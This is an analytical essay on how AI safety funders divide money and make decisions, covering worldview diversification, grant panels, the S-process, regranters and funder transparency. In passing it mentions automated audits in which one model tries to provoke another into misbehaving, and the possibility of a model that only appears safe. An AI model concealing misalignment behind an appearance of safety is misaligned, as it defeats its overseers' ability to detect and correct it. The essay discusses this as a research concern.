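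Another of Karnofsky's arguments treats the worldviews as people with different values, who must agree on how to use their money before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets the most should support everybody's main causes up to the point of diminishing returns. He estimates that the rich one would achieve half as much for its own cause as it could have, while the others would gain far more. This seems fair, but real donors already know who has the money, so the argument will persuade only those who want to be fair.

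The practical arguments for spreading the money are easier to accept. A funder with experienced staff in several fields can move quickly if it changes its mind about which matters most. It can also learn more from its record. A single long shot will probably fail even if it was well chosen, but a funder that backs ten can expect an occasional success and should worry if it never has one.

Karnofsky thought this policy made no sense for a person giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause was far better than the rest.

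Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, a later version of the essay, names four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. It mainly argues that such worldviews have no common scale, because they disagree about what kind of thing matters as well as how much. Coefficient Giving therefore generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, and accepts that this will not do the most good by any single standard.

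This argument is much less useful for dividing an AI budget. People who want a halt and people who want more alignment research mostly agree that a catastrophe would be terrible, but they disagree about factual questions such as how much time is left and how hard alignment is. Their strategies can be compared on a common scale, the chance of catastrophe, though nobody can measure it accurately. A funder that spreads its AI money therefore has to justify doing so by diminishing returns and by what it learns from funding several strategies.

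### What fixed budgets can waste

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objected to giving each cause a fixed amount every year. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that health and catastrophic risk each get $10 million a year. In the first year, a good one for health projects, the best unfunded health project would have produced 10 units of health for $1 million, while the weakest funded risk project produces 2 units of risk reduction for the same amount. In the second year, a bad one for health projects, the weakest funded health project produces only 4 units for $1 million, while an unfunded risk project would have produced 5. If the funder had moved $1 million from risk to health in the first year and the same amount back in the second, it would have gained 6 units of health and 3 units of risk reduction.

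Coefficient Giving can't answer this by saying that its worldviews have no common scale, because each worldview gains by its own standard. A better reply is that nobody knows in the first year what the second will bring. Sempere concedes that estimates of value for speculative causes are very rudimentary, but he thinks better ones would cost less than $10 million, which is little for a foundation with tens of billions of dollars.

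He considers two remedies. The worldviews could trade, or the funder could decide how much it values progress in each cause and move money until the last dollar does equal good in each. He prefers the second, because the terms of any trade would depend on how hard each side bargained. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had suggested something in between, with one worldview giving up a modest, ordinary amount of good if this allowed another to do a huge and unusual amount. This would catch the biggest missed opportunities but not the small ones in the example.

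In *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking*, Chappell (2024) likes the general policy but doubts that Open Philanthropy's list of worldviews justified its spending, especially its substantial support for conventional health charities. The choice of worldviews affects how much each cause receives. A funder that gave equal shares to Coefficient Giving's four worldviews would put 25 per cent of its money into catastrophic risk. If it then merged health with scientific progress, that share would rise to a third, even if the funder had learned nothing new about AI.

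### Coefficient Giving's three pillars

Coefficient Giving also spreads its money within its AI budget, since it has no single theory of change. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* sorts the work into three pillars: visibility, safeguards and capacity.

Visibility means finding out what AI systems can do and where the technology is heading. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts and good journalism. Developers can't fully predict a model's abilities before training it, so without this work people might discover a dangerous ability only when millions are using the model. Safeguards are technical and political measures that make a catastrophe less likely, such as training methods, protection against theft, safety standards and laws. Capacity is mostly field-building, through fellowships, career advice and conferences.

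The pillars describe kinds of work that, like testing, could help with several strategies. This makes it easier to spend money before anyone knows which strategy will succeed. The funder calls such work robustly good across many futures.

Coefficient Giving also funds people who contradict each other, which is a cheap way to learn if somebody acts on what they say. One grantee found that language models could help people with little laboratory training to develop new pathogens. Another, RAND, found that the models of the time did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. The two studies looked at somewhat different conditions, so both could be right. Coefficient Giving also held a contest for essays that might change its views on AI risk, and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged its thinking.

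However, the funder isn't neutral about everything. Berger and Oehlsen think it very important that democracies keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries. They mention research on international institutions, which a halt would need, but none of their examples of useful work is a campaign for a halt. This choice may be reasonable, since racing conflicts so badly with negotiating a halt, but it means the three pillars cover less of the disagreement in the field than one might expect from a funder with no single theory of change.

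### From the marginal dollar to the large organisation

Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar spent on something. Berger writes in his 2026 letter that Coefficient Giving has historically tried to equalise it within causes and sometimes between them. This rule produced the 69–31 split. In practice, the funder sets a standard of cost-effectiveness and funds whatever meets it. It doesn't need a strong view about strategy, so it can rely on applicants who know their own field better than it does.

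The rule works well for comparing existing projects. But many of Coefficient Giving's best grants became possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or in effect built the organisation themselves. These grants were then far better than the standard required. A grantmaker who only compared the next dollar across existing groups would never have found them.

Berger therefore wants to shift attention towards ambitious goals and "absorptive" organisations, which can grow and put a lot of money to good use. He wants some grantmakers to take responsibility for a whole problem, as Andrew Snyder-Beattie has done at Coefficient Giving with the risk of engineered pandemics. Starting an organisation takes much more staff time per dollar than increasing an existing grantee's budget, and the same grantmakers do both. Berger warned in March that, as a result, AI giving might not rise dramatically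 in 2026. He prefers growth in later years if he has to choose.

He still makes marginal comparisons. Good projects need more money than the funder has, and its teams will differ in how much they concentrate on new organisations. He also worries about funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees almost like subcontractors. This is a real danger because whoever recruits a founder also tends to choose the new organisation's purpose. A wrong choice is much harder to correct in an institute with 100 employees than in a one-year grant.

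The shift makes sense if money for AI safety is about to grow faster than the number of good projects, as the promised gifts from AI fortunes suggest. It makes less sense if transformative AI is only a year or two away. The funder has partly allowed for that possibility by having Claire Zabel, one of its senior staff, build a team to prepare for short timelines.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described a "portfolio approach" to research, based on how difficult alignment might be. If alignment was easy, existing training methods would already be largely sufficient, and Anthropic might then help governments with AI's effects on jobs and international power. In the intermediate case, it would look for safe ways to train powerful systems and encourage others to use them. If alignment was practically impossible, the company would try to persuade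 the world's institutions to prevent the development of dangerous AI.

Anthropic planned to focus mainly on the intermediate scenarios, where it thought safety research would make the most difference. An employee answering questions under Anthropic's post said that staff views averaged out to roughly equal odds on every level of difficulty, with little evidence either way. The employee added that research at the time was in some ways more focused on the optimistic scenarios, because raising the chance of success there from, say, 20 to 30 per cent looked comparatively easy. Interpretability was a riskier bet for the pessimistic scenarios, but if it worked in time, it might reveal a model that only appeared to be safe.

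Other commenters saw a conflict between the scenarios. Anthropic trained leading models partly to study them, which is fine if alignment is easy but very dangerous if it is nearly impossible. One commenter thought even a 33 per cent chance of a really pessimistic scenario was a lot to accelerate towards. Another complained that such wide uncertainty let the company justify building larger models whatever anyone said, since it could always appeal to a different scenario.

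Anthropic relied on the familiar argument that researchers need strong models to study. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't remove the conflict. A funder can give 69 per cent of its money to research and 31 per cent to a slowdown, but a company either trains a model or doesn't. It has to choose one action for all three scenarios, and a mistake would be much worse in one of them.

No later document has formally replaced the three scenarios, and *Core views* was still on Anthropic's website in July 2026 with no notice that it was out of date. But Anthropic's roadmap now sets dated goals and describes the protections the company expects to have as AI becomes more capable, not what it would do if alignment proved easy or hard. The closest equivalent to the old plan for the pessimistic scenario is a promised policy proposal on the pace of AI development. But that proposal is a response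 to AI speeding up its own development, and Anthropic could publish it without deciding how hard alignment is.

Meanwhile, some of the company's researchers have become more optimistic. Jan Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that alignment increasingly looks solvable. Anthropic's models became much better aligned over six months of 2025, according to automated audits in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving. Simple changes to training also had large effects. He thinks people needn't align a superintelligence themselves if they can build a trustworthy automated alignment researcher.

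His colleague Evan Hubinger is more worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) he agrees that current models are mostly well aligned, but points out that people can still read and understand what these models do. He worries most about training AI to pursue goals in the real world over long periods, for example by running a company, which developers had hardly begun to do. Two years earlier he had given this a 20–25 per cent chance of being catastrophic. Hubinger seems right that the hard scenarios remain open, because good results on models people can check are weak evidence about models they can't.

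He also supports the plan for an automated researcher, but wants people to keep working on the hardest parts of alignment themselves, in case the automated researcher arrives too late or they can't align it. This is an argument for a portfolio within alignment research, and it doesn't depend on any view about the best split between research and a slowdown.

### A regranter who concentrates

*My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* takes the opposite approach to Coefficient Giving. The writer, who makes grants through the regranting scheme Lightcone Commons, funds almost nothing that isn't about unaligned superintelligence. This is because the writer firmly believes that, without much better alignment theory, such a system would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe.

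This rules out most current safety work, including most of the testing, interpretability and conventional field-building that larger funders support. The regranter wants to fund theory ambitious enough to apply to systems far cleverer than people, and automated research directed at that theory. Other money could go to attempts to delay superintelligence, courses that explain its risks, and preparation for a future with more time than expected. The strategy concentrates on one threat but uses several remedies, which help each other, since a delay gives the theorists longer to work.

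It also fits Karnofsky's exceptions. The regranter is very confident and expects most grants to be under $50,000, mainly for individuals and tiny organisations. Grants that small are unlikely to exhaust the good opportunities in a field.

The regranter prefers people with strong views who have already built something useful, but will also support very capable people who are still confused about what to do and want time to work it out. Funding the second group provides some of the learning that a narrow strategy would otherwise lack, because a grantee may find a better idea than the regranter's. If the regranter is wrong about superintelligence, the mistake will cost a fairly small amount of money, and larger funders will still be paying for evaluations and defences. The same strategy would do more harm if a funder of Coefficient Giving's size adopted it, because many of the projects it dropped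 would have no other source of funding.

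## Who decides: staff, panels and independent grantmakers

A project that one funder turns down can still get money from another, sometimes only because the second funder combines opinions differently. A panel that averages its members' scores will usually reject a plan that one expert loves and two fear, but under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure, the one enthusiast's support can be enough to get it funded.

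### Specialist staff

Coefficient Giving employs specialists in subjects such as technical safety and AI policy, who publish requests for proposals describing the kinds of work the funder wants to support. The staff investigate promising applications, and Coefficient Giving recommends grants for Good Ventures or another donor to fund. Either the staff or the donor can reject a grant, and Good Ventures rejects some that the staff consider outstanding.

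A grantmaker who reads proposals on one subject all year can compare an applicant with dozens of similar ones, but few people do this work. In *manifund 2025 regrants*, the funding platform Manifund argues that programme officers at large funders are responsible for hundreds of grants and are often too busy to help the people they fund. Manifund competes with these funders for donors, but Berger's warning that staff time would limit Coefficient Giving's AI grants in 2026 supports its argument. The shortage also slows decisions, especially when staff are helping to start an organisation.

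A request for proposals also attracts mainly projects that staff thought to ask for. Big funders tend to leave small, early projects to others because a $25,000 grant may need nearly as much checking as a large one.

### A panel that averages its scores

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) relies on a group of fund managers to decide on grants. Its managing director, Caleb Parikh, also led the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made similar small grants. According to the ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, one manager investigates each application, writes an assessment and gives a score from −5 to +5. Other managers can then read the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Other reviewers check matters such as charity law, but these checks hardly ever stop an approved application. The applicant then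 signs the paperwork and receives the money.

No manager has a formal veto, but one low score can block a project. Scores of 5, 5 and −3 average 2.3, so the project fails, while scores of 3, 3 and 3 pass. Because scores stop at 5, managers also cannot show that one excellent project is a hundred times better than another. This matters for the ARM Fund because it believes in hits-based giving.

Such a panel can still back an unusual project if enough members like it. The same team, then working as the LTFF, was the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders were sceptical of anything less technical than papers and dense blog posts. The grant was partly a test of whether videos could work, and Miles has since reached hundreds of thousands of people.

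The ARM Fund's published procedure sets no deadline for a decision. The LTFF's managers spent most of their time on other jobs, so how quickly a panel like theirs decides depends on how much spare time its members have.

### One person with a budget

Regranters can award grants without persuading a panel. Manifund, which gives AI safety specialists budgets to award as grants, says these regranters form closer relationships with the people they fund and can offer advice and introductions as well as money. It compares them to successful start-up founders who invest in the next generation of companies, and to forecasters who gain influence in a prediction market by being right. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because nobody knows how much risk an AI safety grant removed, whereas people can see whether a start-up succeeded or a forecast came true.

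The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has tried to supply the missing feedback through *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, which gives about 40 people, called speculators, a combined budget of about $20 million for quick grants. A decision can come within a week, according to *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, though the fund promises no particular speed. A speculator's budget grows if the SFF's slower main process later values their grant highly, and it can also shrink. This rewards speculators for predicting what the main process will like, so it encourages good grants only to the extent that the main process judges them well.

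The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* warns that individuals choose the speculation grants, which may not fit the fund's long-term vision. The grants are largely meant to work this way, but it means a mistaken grant can be paid before anyone else notices the mistake.

Regranters tend to miss people they have never met. In *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, an anonymous regranter prefers to fund people they have already seen doing good work. Friendship with a grantee is not an obstacle, but being the regranter's partner or a plausible romantic interest is. Years of working with somebody reveal more about their skill and character than an application form does, but they don't help a regranter assess equally capable strangers.

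### How the S-process works

Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the fund distributed about $2 million in its late 2019 round. It recommended $34 million in its 2025 round. Tallinn developed the fund's grantmaking procedure, the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"), with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka.

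An applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) normally needs a speculation grant before the main process will consider the application. SFF says that over 95 per cent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had one. Advisers called recommenders then read the applications. Each recommender gives every application a marginal value function, which is their judgement of how much good the next dollar would do after the applicant has received a given amount (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Software simulates the recommenders taking turns to hand out money, each choosing whatever they value most at that moment. They discuss their disagreements, change their numbers and run the simulation again.

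Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to give, and values the first and second $100,000 at 10 and 4 for group A, and at 7 and 6 for group B. The recommender gives the first $100,000 to A, because 10 is the highest value. Another $100,000 for A is worth only 4, so the remaining $200,000 goes to B, where the two grants are worth 7 and 6. B gets twice as much as A, although A had the best single use for the money, because the value of each additional $100,000 falls more slowly for B.

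Now suppose there are two recommenders, Ana and Ben, with $200,000 each. Ana has the values above. Ben thinks A is harmful, values B at 9 and 6, and values the first $100,000 for a third group, C, at 5. Ana sees no value in C. They take turns, and Ana goes first.

| Turn | If Ana is honest | If Ana hides her interest in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana | A | A |
| 2. Ben | B | B |
| 3. Ana | B | A |
| 4. Ben | C | B |
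| Result | A $100,000, B $200,000, C $100,000 | A $200,000, B $200,000, C nothing |

Ben cannot stop A from getting money, however dangerous he thinks it is. His zero for A has the same effect whether he thinks it dangerous or merely useless. Ana also gains by giving dishonest numbers. By her own values, the honest result is worth 23 and the dishonest one 27, because Ben then pays for all of B and she can give more to A. The process therefore depends on recommenders who care more about giving honest numbers than about winning, and on a funder who can stop inviting those who don't.

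Groups can also get more money by saying they could use more. By default, the software that recommenders used in 2021 modelled the value of each extra dollar to a group as falling in a straight line, reaching zero at the last dollar the group could use. If a recommender's budget runs out when an extra dollar does half as much good as the first, a group that can use $200,000 gets $100,000. If it persuades the recommender that it could use $400,000, it gets $200,000. Recommenders can correct for this by adjusting the curve, but only if they notice the problem.

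Tallinn, the funder, states how much he values giving each recommender more money to direct, and he can adjust the final amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says funders always have the final say, so he can refuse any grant. Recommenders can't veto one another's grants.

### What the S-process funded in 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its process generally favours projects that excite at least one recommender, rather than projects that excite all of them. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes a $667,000 recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a company, although at least two of the twelve recommenders publicly disowned that recommendation. A panel that averaged scores might well have rejected the company.

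By one recommender's account, each of the six recommenders in 2021 would have returned a substantial part of the money if they had controlled all of it. Together they spent nearly all of it, because each found different projects worth funding. Depending on how good their judgement was, this either funded several neglected ideas or lowered the standard for funding.

The fund has partly corrected for the bias towards enthusiasts. In 2025 it added a simulated participant, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", whose values are the average of everyone else's. It directed $3.6 million, about a tenth of the total. It accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI, which suggests many recommenders liked FAR.AI but did not rank it at the top.

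In its 2025 round, the fund planned separate budgets for two groups of three specialist recommenders. One group was concerned with fairness and the other with freedom, and the fund expected each group to direct $2–4 million. The fairness group directed $1.8 million and the freedom group $14 million. The difference probably partly reflects whom Tallinn trusts, since he sets how much money each recommender controls.

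A round takes six to eight months, which is slow for a field where the leading model may change twice in that time. Speculation grants partly offset the delay. The other weakness is the recommenders' limited time. In 2021 they had a few long meetings and many hours of reading to cover dozens of groups, so they relied heavily on existing impressions, and some six- and seven-figure grants went ahead after little investigation. Groups they had never heard of were at a disadvantage here too.

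### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) announced a platform that opens the S-process to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if other funders matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz offered about $5 million. Habryka planned to announce the results by 23 October.

Each evaluator (the platform's term for a recommender) ranks projects in the order they should be funded. Funders can rank projects themselves or rank the evaluators they trust. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If a funder with $3 million wants to give a project up to $100,000 and one with $1 million wants to give it up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000, at $75,000 and $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000 in total. This is fairer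 than letting the first funder to commit pay for everything, but a funder can still save money by hiding its interest in a project that somebody else is sure to support.

Nobody can block another funder's grant. Once the funders have approved their final allocations, they must pay within two months or permanently lose their place on the platform. Habryka expects to hold a round every three months, with money arriving up to a month after the decision, and to let selected people make small grants immediately. If one of these people gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project repays them. They lose money only on projects that the round rejects, which gives them a reason to act quickly but carefully.

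Evaluators earn 2 per cent of the money that follows their recommendations. This pays them for substantial work, since Habryka expects a new evaluator to need at least 40–50 hours. But they earn nothing for advising funders to wait for better projects.

| Procedure | Who can stop a grant | Speed | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | The staff, then the donor | Limited by staff time | Small projects and ideas nobody asked for |
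| Averaging panel | Any member who gives a low enough score | Limited by members' spare time | Projects that divide the panel |
| Regranter | Usually only the regranter | Sometimes a week | People the regranter doesn't know |
| SFF's S-process | The funder, but no recommender | Six to eight months, with quick grants before then | Dangers that only the sceptics see |
| Lightcone Commons | Each funder, for its own money only | Two to three months, with some grants sooner | Dangers that only the sceptics see |

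### When one yes is enough

Five independent funders are much less likely than one to overlook a good project, but they are also more likely to fund a harmful one. Suppose each has a 50 per cent chance of recognising a good project. The chance that all five miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, so at least one funds it 97 per cent of the time. If each also has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that all five refuse it is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so it gets funded 41 per cent of the time.

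When several people can each take an action alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens, and that person is often the one who has made the biggest mistake. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or careless. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. They recommended that people in this position discuss the decision, allow for the likelihood that they are the outlier, or accept the group's judgement.

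Different voting rules give very different results with the same five funders.

| Rule | Harmful project funded | Good project funded |
|---|---|---|
| One funder decides alone | 10% | 50% |
| Any one of five is enough | 41% | 97% |
| Two of five must agree | 8% | 81% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.9% | 50% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 3% |

Requiring a second supporter gets more good projects and fewer harmful ones funded than relying on a single funder. Compared with letting anyone act alone, it lowers the share of good projects funded by 16 percentage points and the share of harmful ones by 33. If a harmful project does as much damage as a good one does good, letting anyone act alone is the better rule only when good projects outnumber harmful ones by more than about two to one. That may well be true of courses and small research grants, but it is harder to believe of campaigns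 that could turn a government against AI regulation, or of research that could speed up AI development.

Giving everyone a veto would be worse than the unilateralist's curse it is meant to prevent, because it would block 97 per cent of the good projects. The 2021 recommenders had a weaker power, the right to keep a grant off the public list. They unanimously gave it up so that they could publish every grant without seeming to endorse them all. One of them later suggested letting recommenders enter negative numbers, visible to everyone, for projects they thought harmful. This seems a good idea, because it would distinguish harmful projects from useless ones without letting one person stop a grant.

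The calculation exaggerates both the gain and the danger if the funders aren't really independent, and in this field they often aren't. Five funds that rely on the same dozen people will miss many of the same good projects and fund some of the same bad ones. For example, Nate Soares of MIRI and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz were recommenders for the SFF in 2025 and signed up as evaluators for Lightcone Commons. Habryka helped to design the S-process, was a fund manager at the LTFF, and runs Lightcone Infrastructure, for which the SFF recommended $1.3 million in 2025.

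### What another funder's refusal tells you

The curse is a reason for a funder to take other people's refusals seriously. The anonymous regranter disagrees, and thinks people who worry about such refusals are mostly managing their reputations.

Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that half of all projects are good and half are harmful, and that a funder likes one of them. Funders like good projects five times as often as harmful ones, so there is an 83 per cent chance that this one is good. They refuse good projects 50 per cent of the time and harmful ones 90 per cent of the time, so each independent refusal multiplies the odds that the project is good by 5/9. If the funder learns that four others have independently refused the project, the chance that it is good falls to 32 per cent, and the funder should probably refuse it too.

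But if three of the four copied the first, only one refusal counts, and the chance is 74 per cent. If all four refused for reasons unrelated to the project's merits, it is still 83 per cent. How much to defer therefore depends more on why the funders refused than on how many did.

Many refusals have little to do with merit. The SFF can't recommend money for an individual researcher without a sponsoring organisation, and it can readily support companies in only four countries. The regranter is right that projects refused for such reasons can be bargains, but it would be a mistake to assume this about a project that four funders had examined and found dangerous.

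Lightcone Commons will probably make evaluators' reasons easier to find. It has imported applications from the LTFF, Manifund and another platform, and it encourages evaluators to share their assessments with all participating funders and other evaluators. Sharing also makes it easier for evaluators to copy each other. An evaluator who reads a harsh comment before forming an opinion may repeat it, and the next reader will then see two objections instead of one. Evaluators could avoid most of this copying by recording their own view before reading anyone else's.

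### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF made more than 820 grants after 2017, worth just under $35 million in total and about $43,000 on average. In 2026 its managers decided to leave and close it. Parikh gave his reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, and noted that his colleagues might not share all of them.

The fund was less needed than when it started. Few others paid for AI safety work then, but several funders now run large programmes for technical research, policy and people changing careers. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable, such as Habryka's platform.

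Parikh also objected to the fund's legal constraints. The LTFF belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and many of the grants that excited him most caused it trouble because they went to individuals or companies, or supported work close to politics. Most of the fund's grants were straightforward, but he found himself considering only those the charity could comfortably handle. He thought its caution was reasonable but didn't want to work within it. An applicant whose project he never seriously considered for this reason would have learned nothing about its quality.

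Grantmakers are in short supply, and billions of dollars are on the way. Parikh thinks the ability to notice important things that others have overlooked, and act on them quickly, is scarcer than the capacity to read applications. He argues that full-time grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing research, so they rarely develop the deep knowledge needed to back an unfashionable idea. The LTFF therefore relied on people who mostly did the kind of work they funded.

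This is plausible, and the grant to Robert Miles is some evidence for it. But people who work in a small field are also likely to be friends, colleagues or rivals of the applicants, and they have less time for applicants they don't know.

The LTFF's managers didn't hand its name to a new team, because the fund's record reflected the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, took the same view in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* and won't rely on its evaluation of the LTFF when judging the successor.

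About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, where Parikh and Habryka could still help choose the grants. Lightcone waived its fees on this money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter replied that fees were the lesser problem, since many recipients would probably be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

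### The Transformative AI Fund

The other $0.9 million or so was to start the Transformative AI Fund, also at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its head, Lowe Lundin, previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. The fund mainly supports technical safety, governance, and fields that help with both, such as forecasting. Most grants will be below $150,000, and the team doesn't expect to make any above about $1 million.

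The fund's founders believe that the field lacks organisations more than it lacks money. A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether somebody tries an idea or takes a safe job, and a group that never starts can't use a large grant later. The fund therefore accepts applications at any time from people with or without connections, and expects most grants to achieve little. It aims to reply quickly but has not yet set a target time, and it plans to publish quarterly reports so donors can judge it.

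Lundin works full-time and is hiring others to do the same, the opposite of the LTFF's approach. The team cites the Animal Welfare Fund, a related fund that it believes owes its recent success to a full-time leader. One successful fund in another field is weak evidence, but full-time staff are the obvious way to answer hundreds of small applicants promptly. It is less clear that they are the best people to spot an idea that everyone else has dismissed. Parikh will advise the new fund and may supply some of that judgement.

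Parikh describes his reluctance to work within the charity's limits as a personal preference, not a problem the new fund will also face. The fund still covers grants to individuals and companies, and the Centre for Effective Altruism is trying to make them easier. If it doesn't succeed, the new team may have to choose between deciding slowly and funding safer projects, and some applicants will have to look for a regranter.

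## What funders and research groups publish and what they withhold

Most organisations in this field publish something, but a list of grants doesn't show whether the money did any good or what else the funder might have done with it. Donors choosing between funds would like to know what each fund's grants achieved. Applicants looking for another funder would do better if they knew why the last one turned them down.

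### Five things to publish

An organisation can publish the strategies it considered, its reasons for rejecting some of them, its estimates of how much good its work would do, its grants and the reasons for them, and its results. For example, a funder that pays for tests of AI models may have considered campaigning for a halt to AI development and rejected the idea because it expects China to refuse inspections, a prediction that an expert on China could dispute. It may estimate that spending $1 million on tests reduces risk by 0.0005 percentage points. In its grant record, it would name the testers it funded and explain why it chose them over others. Two years later, it might report that a developer delayed a release because of the tests.

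The table covers what six organisations had published by early December 2026. "Not found" doesn't mean the organisation has never published the information. MIRI spends its money on its own research and advocacy, so its entry under grants describes its budget.

| Organisation | Strategies considered | Why it rejected some | Estimates | Grants and reasons | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Three pillars for AI, with examples | General reasons, such as doubt about whether a policy would help | Not found for individual AI grants | Databases of most grants; short summaries only until mid-2025 | Yearly reviews |
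| Transformative AI Fund | The case for small, early grants | Reasons for leaving out most biosecurity and nuclear work | Not found | Public database; explanations of some grants promised | First report promised by the end of 2026; not found |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Not found | Not found | Not found | Recipients and sums; some recommenders publish their own views | Not found |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its chosen programmes | Not found | Not found | Brief reasons for programmes; full list of grants not found | Not found |
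| Founders Pledge | Two gaps it wants to fill | Not found | Not found | Five grants from early 2026, with sums and reasons | Not found for these grants |
| MIRI | Its past strategies and four scenarios for AI policy | Yes, in outline | Risk ratings in words | Some budgets and lists of work, in some years | Papers and a book; little on its secret research |

The columns for rejected strategies and estimates have the fewest entries. Estimates of risk removed are so unreliable that a funder may reasonably hesitate to publish them, but a funder can explain in one sentence why it rejected a strategy. EA Funds, the part of the Centre for Effective Altruism that runs the Transformative AI Fund, says the fund excludes biosecurity and nuclear work unconnected with AI because it sees fewer opportunities there and has little expertise. A biosecurity group can conclude that a better application won't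 help, but that the answer might change if the fund hires a specialist.

Broader reasons are less useful. Taylor wrote that the OpenAI Foundation chose its first resilience topics because the concerns were already apparent and early work could make a real difference. The same is true of many topics it didn't choose. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* is unusually candid in including a section on why people might not want to donate, but the only reason it gives is that some people doubt AI will be transformative or dangerous, and those people were unlikely to donate anyway.

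Some funders share more with donors than with everyone else. Longview Philanthropy's private Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Longview offers the fund's report on its spending to people considering giving more than $100,000. These people have the most money at stake, but applicants and critics may know more about whether a grant was sensible.

Large foundations can publish more than most of these organisations do. The MacArthur Foundation, for example, publishes the strategies behind its main programmes, evaluation findings and its staff's reflections on them, according to its *Information Sharing*.

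### From full explanations to a database

Open Philanthropy inherited a habit of openness from GiveWell, which Karnofsky had co-founded. GiveWell recommends charities to the public and looks for ones whose merits it can demonstrate with evidence anyone can check. Karnofsky at first thought other foundations kept quiet mainly out of habit or fear of embarrassment. He recalled in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* that he had believed foundations were uniquely well placed to set an example because they don't answer to the public.

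Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy generally published an in-depth account of most grants. When it didn't, it linked to *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that detailed accounts would no longer be the default. His staff had built up knowledge and contacts that were hard to convey in writing. Two posts on why AI risk was a good cause for philanthropists had taken him more than 70 hours but gave only an outline of the reasoning. He also wanted to use the word "transparency" less, because it suggested that Open Philanthropy would explain everything.

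Karnofsky had found that most helpful criticism came from specialists and very little from the general public. This is his hardest argument to answer, because a funder that learns nothing from its readers has little reason to spend days writing for them. He blamed the poor response partly on being unable to make his full case in public, and readers can't correct an assumption they can't see. But Open Philanthropy had been publishing detailed accounts for years by then, and would presumably have noticed if those accounts had attracted much good criticism.

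Publishing grants and the reasoning behind them has benefits besides inviting criticism. EA Funds has found that potential applicants often ask what it supports, and past grants give them an idea of what to propose. A funder's own staff may also want to know, five years later, what their predecessors expected a grant to achieve.

The change eventually went further than Karnofsky had announced. He still planned to write in detail about many grants, and in 2020 Open Philanthropy linked each of 37 grants connected with AI policy to a page on its size and rationale. Muehlhauser added rough guesses of how much of each grant supported AI policy. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the organisation wrote short summaries of most grants until mid-2025. It now lists grants in a database for each fund, usually within a few months.

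Coefficient Giving has published a review of every year from 2016 to 2025, and several compare its progress with its stated goals. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about where the organisation is heading, which was Karnofsky's main aim, but they are unlikely to find out why a particular group received money.

### Showing how sure you are

Reasoning transparency means writing so that readers can see what supports a conclusion and how confident the author is. In his 2017 guide for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser asked authors to start with a summary of their conclusions, point out which considerations matter most, and say how confident they are in each major claim. He also asked them to say what kind of support they have, such as a study they read closely, one they skimmed, an expert's opinion or a hunch.

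Reasoning transparency allows authors to rely on a hunch if they say so. They can therefore publish less and still be transparent, since a single page where the author admits to relying on a hunch can be more transparent than a long report full of references the author hasn't read.

Short grant descriptions often contain no reasoning. Longterm Wiki's *Lee Foster — LLM Misuse Database* reproduces Open Philanthropy's description of a $223,000 grant for a database of attempts to misuse language models and quarterly reports on the findings. The description adds only that the grant belongs to the funder's work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Riley Harris Global Priorities Research Blog* gives the amount ($65,000), the purpose, and the part of the budget the money came from. Neither description explains why the funder chose these people, who was expected to use their work, or what would justify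 a second grant.

Founders Pledge explained more about its $100,000 grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It argued that political support for Britain's AI Security Institute had weakened, that the government could quickly dismantle what had taken years to build, and that rebuilding it would cost far more than defending it now. The grant pays for polling and press work. Someone who knows the British government could dispute this reasoning by arguing that the institute is in no danger or that press coverage won't protect it.

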